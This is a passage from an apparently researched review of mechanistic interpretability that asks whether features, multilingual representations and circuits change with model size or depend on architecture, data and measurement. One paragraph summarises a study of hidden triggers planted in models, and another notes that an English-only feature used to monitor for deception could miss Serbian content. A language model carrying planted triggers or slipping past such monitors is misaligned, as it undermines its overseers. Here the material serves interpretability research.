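Another feature shows a different kind of abstraction, responding to different types of errors in code. It responded to a Python program with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt", to the same mistake in two other programming languages, and to code that divided by zero, but not to the misspelling in ordinary English. When Templeton's group set the feature to a high value on a correct program, Sonnet predicted an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on the faulty program, Sonnet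 predicted the output the program would have had without the mistake.

By contrast, the features Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer transformer included one for nouns likely to follow "the" in biology texts. Anthropic called the earlier features "rather superficial" and said that Sonnet's were deeper and more abstract, reflecting the model's more advanced capabilities.

The one-layer transformer and Sonnet are at opposite extremes of size. A one-layer transformer can do hardly any processing before it predicts the next token, so it is a poor stand-in even for GPT-2 small. The autoencoders were also trained on activations from different parts of the models, and Sonnet's were much larger. Templeton and colleagues picked these examples because they were easy to interpret, and had trouble measuring how reliably a feature responds to all text that fits its description.

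Whether a model has features that respond to images depends on its training as well as its size. Sonnet can take images as input, and a model of any size that can't will never have such features. A model trained on images and text together can have them without being a large language model. Gabriel Goh and colleagues showed this in 2021 with CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. One of its neurons responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the word "spider".

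### Does training text in one language affect answers in another?

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) compared four model sizes by estimating which training passages most influenced their outputs, rather than by examining features. In the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages often just shared some words with the output. In the largest, with 52 billion, they were more often about a related theme.

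Grosse's group took the ten most influential passages for each of two English queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and estimated the passages' influence again. In the 810-million-parameter model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries. Their influence grew gradually across the models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion parameters.

This is the most direct support for the claim about size, since it covers four models and shows a steady change. But the detailed comparison uses two queries and two translations of each. The smallest model may also have been bad at Korean and Turkish. It could have had shared features for languages it knew well and still shown no influence in this test.

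Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported a similar trend in 2023 for a more abstract property, whether a statement is true. They looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. A direction learned from one kind of statement worked better on other kinds in larger Llama models than in smaller ones. They suggested that smaller models represent more superficial properties of the statements, and that a general representation of truth develops with scale. Their smallest model had 7 billion parameters, so their results don't show what happens in models the size of GPT-2.

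### Several sizes of the same open model

Karne repeated the Serbian experiment on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. As in the 27-billion-parameter version, English sentences and Russian paraphrases overlapped far more than unrelated sentences did. Changing only the script had the least effect at every size. The curves were noisier in the smallest model, but it clearly had features that respond to the same content in different languages.

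Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, measured how far languages share attention heads, rather than features. The model had to produce the verb form that fits a subject, such as "hablo" after "yo" and "hablas" after "tú" in Spanish. For each language, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on a prompt with a different subject, and recorded how far this moved the answer towards the other verb form. They then calculated how closely the pattern of important heads matched between languages.

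Among languages that change the verb in this way, the average correlation was 0.59 in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. English was more like these languages in the third person singular, where "speak" becomes "speaks", than in forms where the verb doesn't change, so the sharing depended on what the grammar required.

Gidi's group also compared five sizes of the multilingual model BLOOM, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, three sizes of Qwen2 and two of Gemma 2. Similarity between languages rose with size in some families but levelled off or barely changed in others. It also generally rose during the training of BLOOM-1.7B. If the larger of two models has also trained for longer, either its size or its extra training could explain greater similarity.

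Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, found much larger differences between families than between sizes. Five models solved the same school mathematics problems in six languages. The researchers trained an autoencoder that allows 128 active features at a time, and counted how many of the 128 were active in both of two languages:

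| Model | Features shared between two languages |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion and 4 billion | From 11–15% in earlier layers to 50–62% in later ones |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4–6% |
| Phi-3 Mini, 3.8 billion | 1–17% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 87–96% |

The two Qwen models had similar results at every relative depth, although one has more than twice as many parameters as the other. Gemma and the larger Qwen model had very different results despite being about the same size.

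Some of these differences probably come from how they were measured. The researchers kept only problems that a model solved in all six languages, which left 202 for the larger Qwen model and 60 for Llama, so Llama's autoencoder had much less data to learn from. The shares also include any features active on all mathematical text, whatever the problem. In Karne's experiment, another Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, had far more overlap between translations than between unrelated sentences, so the very low figure for Llama 3.2 may not be typical of the family.

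*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied hidden triggers planted in models, one associated with French and one with German, and looked for features that reliably detected both. A 1-billion-parameter model had none in any of the 10 layers the researchers could compare, while an 8-billion-parameter model had some in 13 of 27. Planted triggers aren't translations, though, so we can learn little from this about how the models represent ordinary meaning.

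### A small model trained on five languages

The best test of whether small models can have language-independent features is to train one on several languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. The models have 12 layers, like GPT-2 small, and about 178 million parameters.

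They learned features with cross-layer transcoders, the method Lindsey's group had used on Haiku, and gave each feature a multilingual score:

*H* = −(1/log 5) Σ *p*ₗ log *p*ₗ

Here *p*ₗ is language *l*'s share of the text samples on which the feature is active. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43, and one split evenly among all five scores 1.

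In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. So a model close to the size of GPT-2 small showed the same pattern that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku. The score alone doesn't show that the features represent concepts, since a feature for full stops could also score 1. But when Harrasse's group traced how the models completed particular sentences, such as a list of the seasons, they also found groups of multilingual features in the middle layers.

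Harrasse and colleagues also trained models with 4 layers and 68.5 million parameters on simple stories translated into the same languages. Scores were similar across all four layers, without the rise and fall, and they suggest that the pattern requires a minimum size. However, the small models were also trained on different text, and four layers leave little room for separate stages. The similar scores also don't mean that the small models had no multilingual features.

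The tokenizer also mattered. Although Harrasse's group built theirs from equal amounts of text in each language, it still split many Arabic words into small fragments. The early layers, up to layer 3 of only 12, had to put these words back together before the model could represent their meaning. Splitting words mattered much less in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Serbian takes more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin letters, but this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two scripts.

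Languages can share some structure even when separate models learn them. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on a single language and found that their representations grew steadily more similar as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Similarity between mismatched sentences stayed near zero, so this wasn't the false convergence that Gröger and colleagues warned about. Larger models usually train on more text, so the extra text could explain some of the effect that researchers attribute to model size.

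### Does the shared space lean towards English?

A model could also connect its languages by converting everything to English and back. The logit lens can help check this by applying the model's final output step to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict at that point. Wendler and colleagues (2024) used it and found that Llama models working in other languages often predicted an English word in the middle layers before switching to the right language. Lindsey's group describes the position of Wendler and colleagues as a compromise, in which the representations are multilingual but closest to English.

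Haiku's features for largeness work in English, French and Chinese, but they often raise the score of "large" or "big" directly, and more strongly than they raise the French and Chinese equivalents. Other languages depend more on extra features that select the right word. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features are multilingual but that English is the default output.

Harrasse's results suggest that much of this comes from the training data. A model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, had the same rise and fall in multilingual features, so English isn't necessary for a shared space. But in the other models, the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training data increased.

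An imbalance in the data can also make a shared feature less reliable in rarer languages. Karne selected features in Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and that had a label describing their content. In a late layer, these features failed to respond to other versions of the same sentence at different rates:

| Version of the sentence | Features that didn't respond |
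|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 15.4% |
| Serbian in Latin letters | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic letters | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The order in the table matches how common each form probably is in the training text. Russian accounts for about 6–7% of web pages and Serbian for less than 0.3%. The two smaller Gemma models showed the same order, so the problem persisted in the larger model.

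Not all of these failures mean that the feature missed its concept. Karne checked 60 by hand and found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the rest, the label was incomplete. In either case, someone who tested such a feature only in English and then used it to monitor a model for deception could miss the same content in Serbian.

### Shared features that don't do the same job

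Even if a feature is active in two languages, the model may not use it the same way in both. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 22 features in Gemma 2 2B that were consistently active in four translation settings. If these features controlled translation, strengthening them should improve it and removing them should make it worse. Only one feature consistently had both effects. The others had weak effects or effects that changed direction between settings.

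Bogdanov and Huang studied the same problem by taking the features that were active in both languages, replacing their activation strengths in one language with those from the other, and measuring how much the model's next prediction changed. If the features are interchangeable, the change should be small.

A second kind of autoencoder, whose training rewarded similar features for the same problem in different languages, made the languages look more alike in nearly every layer of every model. It also made the exchanges less disruptive per shared feature in all 25 layers tested in Qwen, but more disruptive in all 16 in Gemma. Training can therefore increase the apparent similarity between languages without making the features more interchangeable.

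In Lindsey's experiments on the "small" example, changing the features produced the expected answer in each language, so that result avoids this problem. The comparison between Haiku and the smaller model is still open to it because it only counts active features.

### What GPT-2 can't tell researchers about this

OpenAI removed most non-English pages from GPT-2's training text and trained it on no images. If a study of GPT-2 finds no feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in Korean or in a photograph, that is probably because such a feature would not have helped the model in training. The result is not evidence of what a model with 124 million parameters could learn. Harrasse's work shows that a model only slightly larger can have multilingual features.

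Pythia has much the same limitation because its training text is also mostly English. Gurnee's French neurons detect that a text is in French, which is almost the opposite of representing its meaning independently of language.

Researchers can still use small English models to test whether a mechanism persists when the wording changes, as Hanna did with the greater-than circuit. They could run the same kind of test on larger English models without accounting for how much French or Chinese each was trained on.

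Researchers can study language independence in a small model only if it has learned several languages, as BLOOM-560M has. Harrasse and colleagues have also released their multilingual models and feature dictionaries, so others can check which features are shared across languages without training either from scratch.

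## Is model size the cause? Architecture, training data and measurement

Qwen2.5-7B has more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but it also differs in training data, tokenizer and attention design, and it trained on much more text. If a mechanism from GPT-2 small is missing from Qwen2.5-7B, any of these differences could be the cause, or researchers may have measured the two models differently. Ahmadian's group avoided outlier dimensions in large models through its training choices, and Arora's group found neuron circuits about 100 times smaller when it measured the neurons one step earlier.

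Researchers haven't cleanly separated the effects of model size from those of architecture, training data and measurement. But models of similar size can differ a great deal, and some standard methods work better on one model than another for reasons unrelated to size.

### Grouped-query attention

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key at each position it can attend to, and copies information from those positions as values. When a model generates text, it must reload the keys and values of all earlier tokens for every new token, which is slow.

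Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, reduced this cost with grouped-query attention, which divides a layer's heads into groups. Each head keeps its own queries, but all the heads in a group share one set of keys and values. The output of head *i* in group *g* is

softmax(*Q*ᵢ*K*ᵍᵀ / √*d*) *V*ᵍ

where *d* is the length of the head's query and key vectors. With one head per group, this is the ordinary attention of GPT-2 and Pythia. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads in each layer but only four key-value heads, so seven query heads share each one.

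To test whether this sharing concentrates circuits, Venkatesh removed heads from three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models, starting with the most important, until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. The tasks were IOI, induction on random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. The table shows how many removals this took:

| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
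| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The recall figures are for facts that all three models in a family knew. On every task, the Qwen models needed fewer removals than any Pythia model, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen needed fewer than a 160-million-parameter Pythia. Taken at face value, the table shows that model family matters more than size.

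### Why the Qwen results are hard to interpret

One removal disables a single head in Pythia, but in Qwen it disables a shared key-value head and the six or seven query heads that depend on it. The five top-ranked IOI heads in each Qwen model share one key-value head, so the ranking lists the same removal five times.

Measured by the share of query heads disabled, Qwen's induction circuit may not be more concentrated than Pythia's. Six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could disable up to 36 of its 336 query heads, or 11%, whereas 22 removals in Pythia-1.4B disable 6%. Factual recall still looks much more concentrated in Qwen. One removal disables about 2% of the query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the 50 removals in Pythia-1.4B disable 13%. But Venkatesh gave the Qwen models questions to answer and the Pythia models sentences to complete, so the prompts could explain part of that difference.

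The most important heads for IOI and factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B are in the first layer. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so damage there could make a model worse at almost anything. For example, when Xu tested OLMo 1B on continuing sequences such as days of the week, removing five selected first-layer heads reduced accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, but removing five random heads from the same layer still reduced it by 57.5 points on average.

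As a control for IOI, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. That doesn't rule out the possibility that removing first-layer heads damages the model generally. A better control would be to remove other heads from the first layer, or to check whether the model can still predict ordinary text. First-layer heads can be specific to a task. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. Removing four first-layer heads cut its accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four others from that layer had no effect.

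The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B are also contradictory. Venkatesh's text gives eight removals for factual recall, but the table gives one. The difference matters because Venkatesh describes a sudden transition from eight removals to one between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Other measurements do suggest a change, since removing all the first-layer heads left the smallest model with 34.5% accuracy on the facts and the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 1.7%. If that change is real, size has an effect within a single model family, which complicates the claim in the paper's title, *Architecture, Not Scale*.

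The Pythia figures have problems too. Pythia-160M showed no measurable induction in this test, although other researchers have found strong induction heads in it. The IOI sentences produced an average logit difference of only 0.41 in Pythia-1.4B, whereas Xu measured 4.00 in Pythia-1B with different sentences. When the initial preference is this weak, a small change is enough to count as 80% damage.

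The number of heads in a circuit also depends on how researchers choose them. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu selected heads by where they attend and found that three to six were necessary for induction in every model tested. In Pythia-1B, three heads accounted for 94% of the effect, compared with Venkatesh's 22 heads for Pythia-1.4B. Xu measured accuracy, which was only about 4% before any heads were removed, while Venkatesh measured loss. Accuracy that low can fall to zero long before loss has risen by 80% of the possible amount.

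Isolating the effect of attention requires otherwise matched models, which Ainslie and colleagues have shown how to make with little extra training. They averaged the key and value matrices within each group of heads in an existing model, then trained the model for another 5% of its original steps. The converted version of T5-XXL, a Google model that turns one text into another, averaged 47.1 across seven tasks, against 47.2 for the original, and ran about five times as fast.

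Researchers could hold size, tokenizer and data fixed by converting Pythia-1.4B in the same way and training an unconverted copy for the same number of extra steps. But the converted model might keep traces of its original circuits, so training both versions from scratch would be a stronger test.

### Comparing numbers in six models

All six models in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* use grouped-query attention, so that design can't by itself explain the differences between them. The researchers asked questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and swapped the numbers to reverse the answer. They then patched each head's output from one prompt into the other and measured how much of the original logit difference it restored, where 1 means all of it. These are the effects of the three strongest heads in each model:

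| Model | Strongest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The researchers describe the Qwen circuits as concentrated and the Llama and Gemma circuits as spread out. These scores support that description for Gemma, but Llama's strongest head stands out from the rest at least as much as Qwen2.5 7B's.

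The better evidence that the families differ is the layer at which the answer appears. In the Qwen models, the activations for "yes" and "no" questions were mixed together before the layer with the strongest head and clearly separate after it. In Llama, they had separated by layer 13, two layers before its strongest head. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, well before its strongest head in layer 25. So in Llama and Gemma, the strongest head seems to amplify an answer that earlier components computed.

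This test covered only the two directions in which the activations varied most, so it could have missed an earlier signal in the Qwen models. Size could also explain the difference, because Llama and Gemma are the two largest models. But Qwen2.5 7B is only slightly smaller than Llama 3 8B, and the pattern was the same across a fourfold range of Qwen model sizes.

Xu's comparison of Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE largely rules out size as an explanation, since each model uses about 1 billion parameters per token. One task used prompts of the form "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Alice lives in". Disabling previous-token heads reduced accuracy by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE, but only 6 in Pythia. With the heads intact, Pythia's accuracy was only 49%, compared with 79% for OLMo and 91% for OLMoE, so the difference in mechanism may partly reflect a difference in ability.

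### How combining models can create a correlation

Comparing models within one family avoids many of these problems, but it can still produce a false relationship. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy the next word in a repeated sequence of unrelated words. They ran 75 searches, some with rare words and others with common words.

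In the combined results from all five models, circuits that made up a larger share of their model's connections also had a larger share of connections that appeared for every type of word, with a correlation of 0.96. Within a single model, the average correlation was 0.01.

A made-up example with two models shows how this can happen:

| Model | Connections in the circuit | Share found for every type of word |
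|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 70% |
| Small | 32% | 74% |
| Small | 34% | 70% |
| Large | 2% | 26% |
| Large | 4% | 30% |
| Large | 6% | 26% |

The two columns have a correlation of zero within each model but 0.99 across all six rows, because both numbers are high in the small model and low in the large one. The combined correlation is therefore not evidence that adding connections to a circuit makes it more general. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in combined data disappears or reverses within each group. Bayat Makou and colleagues found such reversals in 47 of the 80 pairs of measurements they used to compare circuits' structure with their performance.

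Model size was associated with 92.3% of the variation in how well the circuits performed, compared with 3.4% for how common the words were. But this doesn't show that the number of parameters caused the variation. Pythia-1B and Pythia-160M have similar numbers of possible connections between their components (roughly 10,000 and 11,500, respectively), and their circuits performed similarly. Pythia-70M differed most, probably because it was bad at the task, with an accuracy of 30–67% depending on the words.

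Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B are a more useful pair to compare. They have the same number of layers and heads, and therefore the same 80,581 possible connections, but the larger model is twice as wide. The larger model's circuits used 2.8% of the connections on average, compared with 4.4% for the smaller model's. Tigges and colleagues had found that circuits usually grow with model size. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Bayat Makou's group chose a separate cutoff for keeping connections in each model, and the cutoff affects circuit size.

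### Repeated searches and repeated training runs

Bayat Makou's group also repeated the search within each model, using new sequences with words of the same type. In Pythia-70M, 68–73% of a circuit's connections appeared in all three searches, compared with only 21–27% in Pythia-1.4B. Yet a circuit from one search worked almost exactly as well on the sequences used for another. A large model seems to have many interchangeable routes, and the search finds a somewhat arbitrary set of them.

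Comparing circuits between a small and a large model is difficult because even two circuits for the same task in the same large model may have little in common. A better test is whether one circuit works on the other's inputs, but researchers can't run this test directly between models with different components. They have to compare what the components do, as Tigges's group did.

The choice of test for a circuit can also matter more in larger models. A strict test keeps only the connections in the circuit, while a looser one keeps every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou's group applied both tests to the connections shared by all types of word. The looser test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 in Pythia-1.4B. A researcher who used the looser test could think that a small set of connections explains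 the larger model, when most of the accuracy comes from connections outside that set.

Training the same model again adds another source of variation. In the PolyPythias runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy was similar between most runs, but individual answers often differed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

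κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *p* is how often two models give the same answer and *c* is how often they would by chance. The result was about 0.5 by the end of training. If chance agreement is 25%, as it might be with four options, the two models give the same answer only 62.5% of the time.

Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs were clear outliers, with sudden spikes in loss and drops in accuracy. The group found no such runs at the smaller sizes. With only one run at each size, a researcher would have a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier at 410 million parameters, and could easily mistake its spikes and drops for an effect of size.

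The general course of training was much more predictable. Measures of how well the models represented grammar, names and topics changed very similarly over training at all five sizes, with average correlations of 0.94–0.99. Van der Wal's group didn't look for circuits, but Xu looked for them in six runs of the 51-million-parameter model and found that each run learned to retrieve the code word using different heads.

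### The logit lens works on GPT-2 but not on every model

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer. In GPT-2, the lens's predictions usually get closer to the model's final answer with each layer. The method failed on EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that model size isn't the reason the logit lens works less well on GPT-Neo than on GPT-2, although GPT-Neo's largest version has more parameters than any GPT-2 model. The lens also worked poorly on BLOOM and on OPT-125M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small. In more than half the layers of both models, its top prediction was often just the last token the model had read.

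The logit lens works only if the middle layers store information in roughly the form the output step needs. It ignores everything the later layers add to the residual stream. If those layers always add roughly the same large vector, leaving it out changes the prediction even when the vector adds no new information about the text. Models can also represent the same information in different directions at different depths, and a few outlier dimensions can make the mismatch worse.

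The tuned lens corrects for this with a small learned conversion for each layer. If *h* is the vector at that layer, it applies the output step to

*Ah* + *b*

where the matrix *A* changes the directions and the vector *b* stands in for the constant that later layers add. The researchers leave the model unchanged and train only *A* and *b*, so that the predictions match the model's own final probabilities as closely as possible. Matching the model's output, not the right answer, gives the lens less reason to learn things the model doesn't know.

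Across models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens gave much better predictions than the logit lens. It also largely removed a bias towards particular tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average token probabilities from the logit lens differed from the model's final probabilities by about 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

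The tuned lens is learned, so it could find patterns that the model doesn't use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that most affected the lens from the model's own activations. Removing them tended to affect the model's predictions too, which suggests that the lens relies on features the model uses. However, the lens needs separate training for each model and layer. Wendler's evidence that Llama models lean towards English in their middle layers came from the logit lens, so repeating the analysis with the tuned lens would be a useful check.

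### Self-repair hides the effect of an ablation

Ablation has a different problem, because the rest of the model may respond to the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another often compensated, even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages backups. They also found that late MLP layers normally reduce the score of the most likely token. If an ablation makes that token less likely, these layers may reduce its score less.

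Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single heads. They first calculated a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through any other component. They then replaced the output with one from unrelated text and compared the actual change in the logit with the change in the direct effect:

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

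Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit. Ablating the head should lower the logit by 0.5, but lowers it by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the ablation measures only 40% of the head's contribution.

Self-repair appeared in many later layers across several model families and sizes, using ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Researchers therefore can't correct for it by multiplying every ablation result by the same number.

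Some of the repair doesn't require a backup component at all. Before the output step, the model divides the residual stream by a number *S* that depends on its length. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so the new divisor *S*′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no later component changes, then

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × Δdirect effect

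Suppose a token has a logit of 15, of which a head contributed 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. When the head is removed, rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 to the logit, and losing the head's contribution subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21 because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. The rescaling also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it helped most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, 99% when they replaced it with the average output, and every time when they replaced it with zero. Two researchers could therefore get different results from the same head in the same model if they used different ablations. Another part of the repair comes from a small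 number of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write, and that have less to cancel when the head is removed.

Rushing and Nanda didn't find a simple rule for how self-repair changes with size. Ablating a head in a larger model could therefore have a small effect because the head contributes less or because the model compensates more. This uncertainty affects Yin and Steinhardt's evidence that larger models rely less on induction heads. It also affects Venkatesh's comparison, since a family with more self-repair would need more removals even if its normal computation used no more heads. Measuring direct effects as well would help distinguish these cases, but it would miss the contribution of a head that works by influencing later heads, such as an S-inhibition head.

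### An experiment that would isolate size

Pythia comes closest to a fair comparison, but each size has only one original run, and the models' proportions change irregularly with size. Training length isn't fully matched either. Every model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which is more than 4,000 per parameter for the 70-million-parameter model but only 25 for the 12-billion-parameter one, so a small model may be at a later stage of its development than a large one.

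A better experiment would train models at four or more sizes, from about 100 million to at least 7 billion parameters, and change as little else as possible:

- All the models would use the same text, tokenizer and attention design, and keep similar proportions of depth to width.
- Each size would have several runs with different starting weights and data orders.
- Researchers would compare models after equal amounts of text, and again at equal loss, to separate size from progress in training.
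- At two of the sizes, they would also train versions with grouped-query attention. This would show whether attention design matters, and whether its effect depends on size.
- A few extra models would vary width and depth separately, because "size" can mean either.

Even the smallest model should do well on the tasks, or researchers will confuse a missing mechanism with a missing ability. For each task, they would measure how much of the effect comes from each kind of head, compare every ablation with ablations of random heads from the same layers, and also report direct effects. They would also need to fix the rules for choosing and testing circuits before looking at the larger models.

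Size would be a convincing cause if the mechanism changed steadily as models got larger, the change exceeded the variation between runs of the same size, and the pattern held for both kinds of attention. If runs or attention designs differed just as much, size would explain little. If models of different sizes differed after training on the same amount of text but not when compared at the same loss, that would suggest the cause was progress in training.

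The main obstacle is the cost of repeated runs at the larger sizes. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another team has trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with Llama 2's design from different starting weights, but hasn't released their intermediate checkpoints. The PolyPythias models are already public, so researchers could begin by repeating the IOI analysis in all ten runs at 160 million and 410 million parameters. That would show how much a circuit varies between runs of the same size, a baseline that most comparisons between small and large models lack.
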